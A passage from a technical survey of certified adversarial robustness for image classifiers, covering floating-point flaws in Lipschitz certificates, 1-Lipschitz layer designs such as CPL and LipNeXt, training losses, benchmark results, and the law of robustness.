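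Even when the certifier uses exact arithmetic, the network itself still rounds. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) points out that a network running on ordinary hardware strictly speaking has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. He searched for pairs of inputs that contradict the exact certifier's guarantees, and found them for all three networks that Tobler and colleagues had tested. These counterexamples had radii from about $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$ at standard 32-bit precision, far below any perturbation of practical interest. At commonly used radii, he found no false certificate for a test image.

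Rounding matters more at lower precision. Murray found contradictions with 16-bit numbers at radii between about 0.0004 and 0.009, a range that includes the illustration's certified radius of 0.0085. The networks differ, so this doesn't show that the certificate would fail, but it would need a separate check at 16-bit precision.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But a 32-bit number stores only about seven digits, so 1,000,000.123 becomes 1,000,000.125, and subtracting the million leaves 0.125 instead of 0.123. These errors accumulate across the many neurons that feed each logit.

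The altered network was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before the change, and the exact certifier still approved 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates. The search could have missed some, so the true numbers may be higher.

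Murray's certifier keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network, separately bounds how far rounding can move the logits anywhere within the radius, and requires the gap to exceed the usual threshold by at least that bound. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. It reduced certified robust accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR10, where extra measurements at higher precision recovered most of the loss. Murray checked the underlying theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it has no formal proof.

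## How are networks built for large certified radii, and how accurate are they?

A large certified radius needs both a small Lipschitz constant and a large logit gap. Networks built for certification usually keep each layer's constant at or below 1, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz, and are trained with a loss that rewards large gaps. Graf and colleagues did not train their models for large certified radii.

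Their designers also try to keep a layer's singular values from falling far below 1. A layer that shrinks the difference between two images tends to shrink the logit gap too, because no later layer can enlarge that difference. The ideal linear layer is therefore an orthogonal matrix, which has singular values all equal to 1 and preserves every distance.

### Three ways to enforce the limit

Brau and colleagues group the methods by whether they apply the Lipschitz limit through the training loss, a formula that produces the weights, or the rule that updates them.

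The penalty behind the Parseval networks described earlier belongs to the training loss. For a weight matrix $W$ it is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^{\top}W-I\|_F^2 ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength. The penalty is zero exactly when all the singular values are 1, and a gradient step on it gives the Parseval update, which moves them towards 1. If $\beta$ and the step size are both one half, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. During training, however, the classification loss pulls on the same weights, so the matrix ends up only close to orthogonal. A certificate then has to use an upper bound on each layer's actual constant.

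A parameterization guarantees the limit by calculating the weights from free parameters. The Cayley transform starts from any square matrix $\theta$, forms $A=\theta-\theta^{\top}$, and returns

$$Q=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1},$$

which is always orthogonal. If $\theta$ has rows $(2,\,0.7)$ and $(0.2,\,-1)$, then $A$ has rows $(0,\,0.5)$ and $(-0.5,\,0)$, and $Q$ has rows $(0.6,\,-0.8)$ and $(0.8,\,0.6)$, which is a rotation. Training changes $\theta$ by ordinary gradient descent, and $Q$ stays orthogonal whatever happens to $\theta$.

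The AOL layer ("almost orthogonal Lipschitz") only guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. It divides each column $i$ of a free matrix $P$ by the square root of $\sum_j |P^{\top}P|_{ij}$. For the matrix from the first section, with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$, the product $P^{\top}P$ has rows $(25,20)$ and $(20,25)$. Both sums are 45, so AOL divides both columns by $\sqrt{45}\approx6.71$. This is the largest singular value of $P$, so the new singular values are 1 and 0.33. For other matrices, AOL may divide by more than necessary.

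Some parameterizations also solve the problem of shortcuts, which made the product bound of the constrained ResNet18 so large. The convex potential layer (CPL) computes

$$x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^{\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b).$$

With a single input, $W=1$ and $b=0$, this is $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which equals $-|x|$. The usual rule for residual blocks gives a bound of $1+2=3$, but the true constant is 1 because the branch can only subtract from the shortcut's slope. The constant is also 1 for every other $W$ and $b$.

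In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), Prach, Brau and colleagues tested seven types of 1-Lipschitz layer in the same architecture, with 24 hours of training on one graphics processor. On CIFAR10, the best version of each certified between 61% and 66% of test images at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141. Layers with a built-in shortcut generally did better than the others. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL after also considering training time and memory.

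The choice of layer made even less difference in a later comparison by Lai and colleagues, who added synthetic images to the training data. Their layer computes an orthogonal matrix that reverses some directions and leaves the others unchanged. It certified 78.3% of CIFAR10 images at the same radius, while six alternatives certified between 76.4% and 78.2%. A layer constrained only by a penalty certified 78.1%.

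### LipNeXt's update

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, put the limit into the update rule. Their weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each update rotates them instead of adding to them. Let $X$ be a weight matrix and $G$ the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The update is

$$X \leftarrow X\exp(-\eta S),\qquad S=\tfrac12\,(X^{\top}G-G^{\top}X),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The matrix $S$ contains only the part of the gradient that rotates $X$, and leaves out the part that would stretch or shrink it.

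Suppose $X$ is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, $G$ has rows $(1,-3)$ and $(1,2)$, and $\eta=0.05$. An ordinary gradient step gives a matrix with rows $(0.95,\,0.15)$ and $(-0.05,\,0.90)$, whose singular values are 0.99 and 0.87. For the rotating update, $S$ has rows $(0,-2)$ and $(2,0)$. The result is a rotation by 0.1 radians, with rows $(0.995,\,0.0998)$ and $(-0.0998,\,0.995)$, so both singular values are still 1.

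The exponential of a matrix is an infinite sum, $I+B+B^2/2+B^3/6+\dots$, and takes a lot of computation. LipNeXt keeps only the first few terms when $B=-\eta S$ is small. In the example it would stop after $B^3/6$, and the singular values would be 0.999996 instead of 1. A thousand such steps would lower them to about 0.996. LipNeXt therefore replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data.

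This update works on matrices, not convolution filters, so LipNeXt needs another way to combine neighbouring pixels. Few convolution filters preserve an image's length, as a filter with weights $a$ and $b$ on two neighbouring pixels shows. To preserve the length of an image with a single pixel of value 1, the weights must satisfy $a^2+b^2=1$. An image with two adjacent pixels of value 1 has a squared length of 2, and the filtered image has a squared length of $a^2+(a+b)^2+b^2=2+2ab$, so $ab$ must be 0. One weight is therefore zero and the other is 1 or −1, so the filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign.

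Hu and colleagues give a general version of this argument and use shifts in their network, LipNeXt. It mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices and, between these, shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, split equally among the four directions. Removing the shifts lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%, perhaps because this loses information about where things were in the image.

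The design is efficient enough to scale to two billion parameters. It also trains stably with 16-bit numbers, but Brau and colleagues caution that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on rounding throughout the process.

### Activations that do not lose the signal

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and so blocks any change in them. If a change is spread evenly over a layer's neurons and half of them are inactive, ReLU reduces the change's length by a factor of $\sqrt2$. After ten such layers only 3% of the length is left, an effect called gradient attenuation. A 1-Lipschitz network can't compensate with larger weights, as an unconstrained network can.

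Limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant can shrink a ReLU network's output more than necessary. For example, a small network can compute the absolute value as $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The layer that turns $x$ into $(x,-x)$ has a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt2$, and so does the layer that adds the two results. To meet a limit of 1 per layer, each must be divided by $\sqrt2$, so the network computes only $|x|/2$. Its logit gaps would then be half as large as the limit allows.

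Most 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use activations that preserve length. GroupSort divides the numbers in a layer into small groups and sorts each group. When the groups are pairs, it is also called MaxMin, and it turns both $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$ into $(3,-1)$, losing only the original order. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the numbers and leaves the rest unchanged.

A pair of numbers can be sorted using an absolute value. Rotating $(-1,3)$ by 45 degrees gives $(-4,2)/\sqrt2$, and making the first number positive and rotating back gives $(3,-1)$. LipNeXt's activation can therefore express anything that MaxMin can when half of the numbers go through the absolute value. The difference in practice is small, at 84.6% against 84.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR10, and the three-quarter setting reaches 85.0%.

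Suitable shortcut connections also remove ReLU's limitation, as in the CPL example, where the output is $-|x|$ at full slope. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. It is unknown whether this extends to several outputs, as in a multi-class classifier.

### Losses that widen the logit gap

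A 1-Lipschitz network needs a logit gap of $\sqrt2\times0.141\approx0.20$ to certify a radius of 0.141. Standard cross-entropy doesn't aim for any particular gap. One common remedy subtracts an offset $m$ from the correct class's logit during training and divides all the logits by a temperature $t$:

$$t\cdot\mathrm{CE}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z-m\,e_y}{t}\right),\,y\right),$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $e_y$ is 1 for the correct class $y$ and 0 elsewhere. With two classes and a gap of $g$ in favour of the correct one, the strength with which an image pushes for a larger gap is $1/(1+e^{(g-m)/t})$.

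| Offset and temperature | Push at a gap of 0.05 | Push at a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $m=0$, $t=1$ (standard cross-entropy) | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| $m=0.4$, $t=0.25$ | 0.80 | 0.08 |

Prach and colleagues used the settings in the second row for a radius of 0.141. With these settings, training concentrates on images with small gaps, including those the network already classifies correctly. A higher temperature favours certificates at larger radii but lowers clean accuracy.

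*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* introduced GloRo, a method that adds an extra class for "not certified". The extra class's logit is the runner-up's logit plus $\sqrt2 L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is the network's Lipschitz bound and $\varepsilon$ is the desired radius. For example, with $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.141$, if the top two logits are 2.0 and 1.7, the extra class has a logit of 1.9. This is below 2.0, so the prediction is certified. If the runner-up's logit were 1.9, the extra class would have the highest logit, 2.1, and the prediction would not be certified. Training with ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, therefore trains the network directly for certified accuracy.

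Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz-constrained network can't give every image a large gap, so training should focus on images that don't already have one. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the offset loss by $(1-p)^5$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class after the offset. The loss at $p=0.1$ is then about 63 times the loss at $p=0.5$, compared with 3.3 times under cross-entropy.

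On CIFAR-100, a small network trained with this loss certified 35.4% of images at a radius of 0.141 and 16.1% at 0.424, compared with 34.1% and 14.4% for cross-entropy. Clean accuracy was nearly the same. In the larger BRONet, the loss helped on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it slightly lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius.

### Certified accuracy today

The table compares BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from their orthogonal layers, with LipNeXt. LipNeXt's results seem to be the best published for 1-Lipschitz networks on these datasets at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.141). All figures are percentages. The last four columns give certified robust accuracy at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 1, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

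| Dataset | Network and parameters | Synthetic images | Clean | 0.141 | 0.282 | 0.424 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | BRONet, 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 | – |
| CIFAR10 | LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR10 | BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 | – |
| CIFAR10 | LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
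| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68 million | No | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet, 75 million | No | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
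| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for radius 1 | No | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

These radii are much larger than that of Graf and colleagues' constrained ResNet18, which had a clean accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-100 and an estimated radius of 0.0085 at a typical gap. BRONet is more accurate on clean images and certifies 40% of them at a radius of 0.141. It also has several times as many weights and trains for 800 passes through the data instead of 200, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

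Larger models help most when there are enough training images. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR10 without synthetic images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.424 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset.

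An older AOL network with 136 million parameters certified 49.0% at that radius, more than either network in the table without synthetic images. Its clean accuracy was only 71.6%, so the ranking of these networks depends on the radius.

### How the certificates compare with attacks

Attacking a certified network shows how much the certificate may understate its robustness. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a smaller BRONet, using the same Euclidean budgets as the certificates. The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures in each cell.

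| Dataset | Clean | Certified and under attack, 0.141 | 0.282 | 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 81.1 | 69.9 to 76.1 | 55.3 to 69.7 | 40.4 to 62.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3 | 40.0 to 47.3 | 28.7 to 41.0 | 19.4 to 35.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 41.0 | 29.2 to 36.3 | 19.7 to 31.7 | 12.3 to 27.5 |

The range widens as the radius grows because the logit gap can shrink more slowly than the certificate assumes, and this difference accumulates over a longer distance. Part of the range could also come from attacks that miss adversarial examples.

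Adversarially trained networks have the highest empirical robust accuracy, which Brau and colleagues put at 74% on CIFAR10 for a network trained on 300 million generated images. That figure is an upper estimate of the network's robust accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with the usual budget of 8/255. Such attacks can move an image a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, about twelve times the radius of 0.141 at which LipNeXt reaches 81.7%. Comparing the two percentages therefore doesn't show which network is more robust.

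It is fairer to compare both kinds of network under the same attack. Under $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack, the larger BRONet classified 68.8% of CIFAR10 images correctly at 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255, far below the record. This BRONet was trained without synthetic images, which accounts for an unknown part of the difference. It was also trained to resist small Euclidean changes.

Other methods give guarantees for the $\ell_\infty$ norm itself, for example by calculating the range of values each neuron can take. The best one listed by Lai and colleagues certified 35.3% of CIFAR10 images at a radius of 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 52.0%. So certifying a large $\ell_\infty$ radius also greatly reduces clean accuracy.

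### How they compare with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also certifies Euclidean radii, by taking a vote over noisy copies of an image. In the class-wise experiments described earlier, a standard smoothed network certified 60% of CIFAR10 images at a radius of 0.25 and 43% at 0.5. LipNeXt trained without synthetic images certified 58.8% at 0.282 and 43.3% at 0.424.

These similar figures are for different radii, and the smoothing result comes from only 500 test images. Smoothing can also do much better than that network. According to Prach and colleagues, it reaches state-of-the-art robustness when a denoising step is first applied to the noisy copies. Hu and colleagues chose a radius of 1 on ImageNet because research on smoothing often uses it, but their results do not include a smoothed network.

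Smoothing's guarantees are also only probabilistic, and reducing the small chance that a guarantee is false takes even more noisy copies. Most smoothing experiments have used 1,000 test images or fewer because of the computation required, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network needs only one pass per image.

The difference in speed matters most when the output is large. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built 1-Lipschitz networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. They computed certificates for 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images in less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable certificates. A more elaborate smoothing method took 1,204 seconds per image.

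### Why certified networks lose clean accuracy

In principle, a Lipschitz limit does not reduce the accuracy a classifier can reach. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022), start from the rescaling argument in the first section. Dividing an ordinary network's logits by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction, so a 1-Lipschitz function can have a decision boundary of any shape. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

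Béthune and colleagues blame the low accuracy of many 1-Lipschitz networks on the loss. In a network without a Lipschitz limit, larger logits keep reducing the cross-entropy loss, so the Lipschitz constant grows during training. In one ordinary network trained on handwritten digits, the weights' largest singular values grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. A 1-Lipschitz network can't enlarge its logits this way, so training at the default temperature of 1 puts too much weight on widening the gaps between logits and too little on accuracy. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR10 with a network of about 400,000 parameters. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, trained for large certified radii without synthetic images, has lower clean accuracy.

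As the temperature rises, training approaches the classifier with the largest average certificate, where certificates for wrong predictions count as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that this classifier can be barely more accurate than guessing, even when the classes don't overlap.

LipNeXt's results on ImageNet fit this account. The two-billion-parameter network has a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 0.141 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. Both versions are 1-Lipschitz, so the Lipschitz constraint can't explain the 16-point difference.

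But even with a well-chosen loss, networks built for large certified radii are less accurate than unconstrained ones. The unconstrained networks in the Parseval experiments had clean accuracies of 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 79.7% on CIFAR-100, while LipNeXt, without synthetic images, reaches 85.0% and 57.4%. Rescaling an ordinary network keeps its accuracy but doesn't enlarge its certified radii, so the lower accuracy comes from requiring accuracy and large gaps together.

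This loss of accuracy isn't inevitable at small radii. When a network correctly classifies two images from different classes, their certified radii can add up to at most the distance between the images. If images from different classes are always more than 0.282 apart, a 1-Lipschitz classifier could in principle classify every image correctly with a certified radius of 0.141. Béthune and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in CIFAR10 are separate. The lost accuracy would then come from the difficulty of learning such a classifier, not from the images.

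Lai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to limited capacity, but their theorem only weakly supports this. It bounds the Rademacher complexity by $L/\tau$ times the average length of an image, where $\tau$ is the gap at which the loss reaches zero. A CIFAR10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, so with $L=\tau=1$ the bound is about 28, but the complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1. Their measurements are more convincing, since no training image had a gap above 2, even when the loss favored large gaps more strongly.

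Another reason is a lack of data. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), Prach and Lampert measured how certified accuracy on CIFAR10 depends on the size of the training set. Brau and colleagues report that each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points. At that rate, moving from 70% to 80% would take four times as many images, and each further gain would be harder to collect enough images for.

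Synthetic images partly substitute for real ones. Adding four million of them to the 50,000 real images doubles the dataset more than six times, which would add about 32 points at the same rate. BRONet gained only about 8 points at a radius of 0.141 and 12 at 0.424. The rate may not hold over such a range, but the shortfall suggests that a synthetic image helps much less than a new real one.

### Why attention is difficult to certify

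None of the networks in the results table uses attention, the core operation of transformers. An attention layer takes a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. The weights come from a softmax over scores, and each score is a product of two tokens. The input therefore determines both the vectors being averaged and their weights.

Three tokens that are single numbers are enough to show the problem. Let them be $\delta$, $R$ and $-R$, let the score of two tokens be their product, and look at the new value of the first token. At $\delta=0$ all three scores are zero, so the weights are equal and the average is 0. If $\delta$ increases slightly, the weight moves from $-R$ to $R$, and the average rises at a rate of

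$$\frac{2R^2+1}{3}.$$

This is 67 for $R=10$ and 6,667 for $R=100$. Because $R$ can be as large as we like, no finite constant covers all inputs. Limiting the size of the tokens would make the constant finite, but it could still be very large.

One solution is to score each pair of tokens by their negative squared distance. In the example, tokens at 10 and −10 then have almost no influence on a token near 0. Luo and colleagues explain that the resulting bound no longer depends on the size of the input values, but still depends on the number of tokens.

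LipsFormer is a transformer that replaces several standard components to obtain a finite Lipschitz bound. Its attention compares the directions of tokens instead of multiplying them directly. It also replaces layer normalization, which divides by the spread of a token's values and so amplifies without limit as the spread approaches zero. The design's main benefit so far has been more stable training. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

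## Does lower capacity in general mean more robustness?

The effect of lower capacity on robustness depends on how capacity is measured. A network can have low capacity by one measure and very high capacity by another. LipNeXt, for example, combines tight limits on its weights with up to two billion parameters. Having few parameters mostly makes a network harder to train for robustness. Keeping the weights very close to their random starting values can leave it easy to attack, whatever the training method. Small weight norms help a network be about as robust on new images as on its training images, but it may not be robust on either.

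### Network size

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks of different sizes adversarially with PGD. On handwritten digits, where attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, they started with a network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 hidden neurons, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under adversarial training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks did learn under adversarial training, and loss on attacked images kept falling as size increased.

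Mądry and colleagues use points in a plane to explain why robustness can require more capacity. A straight line may separate two classes of points. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to a fixed amount, the boundary must also separate the squares around those points. It may then have to bend, and a more complicated boundary takes a larger network.

On CIFAR10, their network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under PGD with a budget of 8/255. The 74% record that Brau and colleagues cite also relied on far more training data, so we can't tell from the improvement how much size alone contributes.

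The benefit of size is less clear under ordinary training. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) tested convolutional networks with increasing numbers of filters on three image datasets. Wider networks resisted FGSM and PGD better, but not the Carlini-Wagner attack, which optimizes a different objective from the training loss. Sun and colleagues conclude that size alone brings no real robustness.

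The gradients of the loss also shrank as the networks grew, so the gain in robustness against FGSM and PGD may come from gradient masking rather than from a decision boundary farther from the inputs.

Newer experiments suggest that the boundary can move as well. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks with up to 2,048 neurons per layer, and convolutional networks, until they fitted at least 99% of their training images. The average distance to the decision boundary, estimated with attacks, grew with width. Masking could inflate that estimate. But for eight-layer networks on CIFAR10, they also divided the average logit gap by a computed bound on the Lipschitz constant, and this ratio grew too. Calculating the ratio involves no attack, so masking can't explain its increase. These networks reached only about 50% test accuracy, though,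 and better classifiers might behave differently.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a theoretical reason why robust networks may have to be large. A model with about $n$ parameters can usually fit $n$ data points, just as $n$ unknowns are usually enough to solve $n$ equations. They prove that fitting the points smoothly takes about $d$ times as many parameters, where $d$ is the number of values in each input.

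The theorem concerns noisy labels between −1 and 1. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label for a given input, which is also the lowest mean squared error that any function can reach on new data. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters does better than this on its training data, with an error of at most $\sigma^2-\epsilon$. Then, with high probability, its Lipschitz constant satisfies

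$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The inputs have a typical length of about 1.

For $n$ = 50,000 images with $d$ = 3,072 values each, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is 55 for a model with $p$ = 50,000 parameters and 3.7 for one with 11 million. It falls to 1 when the number of parameters equals $n\cdot d$, about 154 million.

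The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise. Without it, the true function might be smooth and fit every label.
- Small changes in the parameters change the model's output only slightly, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that the values of any smooth function cluster around their average.

In symbols, isoperimetry requires every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ to satisfy

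$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. Take $d=100$ and $c=1$. A function with $L=1$ then differs from its average by 1 or more with a probability of at most $4\times10^{-22}$. For $L=10$ the right-hand side is above 1, so the condition allows any amount of variation. Suitably scaled Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy isoperimetry.

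Random ±1 labels show why the law holds. To fit them, a function must equal +1 at about half of the points and −1 at the rest, but a smooth function's values cluster, so it rarely takes both. A given function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits all $n$ points in $d$ dimensions with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. The probability that at least one of $N$ such functions fits is at most $N$ times that, so a fit is unlikely unless $\log N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. A model with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like a collection of $e^p$ functions, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent, so it needs about $nd/L^2$ parameters. For 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, that is 100,000 parameters if $L=1$ and 1,000 if $L=10$.

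A simple construction almost reaches this limit by putting a smooth bump of the right height at each training point. Random points in many dimensions lie far apart, so the bumps don't have to be steep. Storing the $n$ points and their labels takes $n(d+1)$ numbers, or 101,000 in the example.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with the experiments on handwritten digits by Mądry and colleagues. The training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, but the pixels depend on each other, so the effective dimension is lower. If it is between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law's estimate is thus closer to the experimental results than that of the classical rule, which suggests tens of thousands of parameters.

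By the same reasoning, a robust ImageNet network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but robust networks of the time had at most about one billion. LipNeXt, with two billion, is still below that range. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative. The effective dimension and the noise level are guesses. The experiments also measured accuracy on new images under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while the law relates training error to a Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

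### Objections and refinements

A large network is not automatically robust, since the law gives only a necessary condition. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) proves this for random features models, two-layer networks in which only the output layer learns. It measures sensitivity as the slope at a test input relative to the input's length. For common activations and high-dimensional data, this sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training examples, however many neurons the network has. The paper also studies a linear approximation of a two-layer network around its starting weights. With a symmetric activation, one that treats $x$ and $-x$ alike, this model does become robust once it has about $nd$ parameters.

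The factor $d$ depends on isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) drop this assumption and prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any data in a bounded region, so their result does not rule out a smooth fit with about $n$ parameters. They also prove a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for models of any size. For 50,000 points in a plane, $n^{1/d}$ is 224, because the points are too crowded for a smooth function to fit noisy labels. In 3,072 dimensions it is 1.004, which is barely a restriction.

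A classifier's Lipschitz constant depends on the scale of its logits, so von Berg and colleagues prove a version of the law for the average distance to the decision boundary. If a classifier from a finite set fits noisy labels, this distance is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, where the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the set replaces the parameter count $p$. With $p=n$, $d=3{,}072$ and inputs of length 1, the bound is about 0.018, ignoring constant factors. A classifier again needs about $nd$ parameters to keep the distance from shrinking as the dimension grows. For networks with continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar upper bound on the logit gap divided by the Lipschitz constant.

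The condition on the size of the parameters is also necessary in general. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that breaks the law with a single adjustable parameter and a very complicated activation. But *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer networks with $m$ neurons and ReLU or another piecewise-linear activation need a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to one logarithmic factor, however large the weights are. This matches the general law, since $m$ neurons have about $md$ parameters. The proof uses the kinks where ReLU neurons switch on. Kinks in different places can't cancel, so a function with a small Lipschitz constant can only have gentle kinks, even if the network's weights are huge.

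*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to data that cluster less tightly, uneven mixtures of distributions, successive samples that depend on each other, and models with several outputs. With $K$ outputs, the lower bound on the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt K$, which is 10 for 100 classes. This factor disappears if the noise doesn't depend on the input.

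The law also has a version for sparse models, in which the number of non-zero parameters replaces $p$, up to a logarithmic factor. Pruning 90% of a network's weights would therefore raise the minimum Lipschitz constant roughly threefold if the network still fitted the noise. Pruning need not raise the actual constant, which may already be far above the minimum.

The law doesn't apply to a model that doesn't fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke mention stopping training early as one way to avoid fitting it. A Lipschitz limit could be another, because the law implies that a model of fixed size can't fit the noise if its Lipschitz constant is too small.

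The constrained ResNet18 of Graf and colleagues may be such a case. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the test error of a good ordinary model as the noise level. The unconstrained network in the Parseval experiments had an error of about 20% on CIFAR-100. The constrained ResNet18 mislabels 36% of its training images, so by this standard it doesn't fit the noise, and the law sets no minimum for its Lipschitz constant. The law does set a minimum for the unconstrained ResNet18, which fits every training image.

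### Staying close to random starting weights

Distance from initialization is a different matter, since a large network can satisfy the law's requirement and still have weights that barely move. Theorists call this lazy training, and they study it because a very wide network can fit its data in this way while remaining simple enough to analyse. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, prove that such networks can be easy to attack. They consider two-layer networks of the form

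$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}a_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_s\cdot x),$$

where the sign of $f$ gives the predicted class. The output weights $a_s$ are random signs that don't change during training. The entries of each $w_s$ start as random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and each $w_s$ stays within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of its starting value for some constant $C_0$. Inputs have length 1.

With high probability, a single gradient step of length about $1/\sqrt d$ then changes the predicted class of a given input of length 1. For inputs of other lengths, the step is about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. On any distribution of such inputs, an attacker with a budget of this order, up to logarithmic factors, can cause an error rate of at least 90%.

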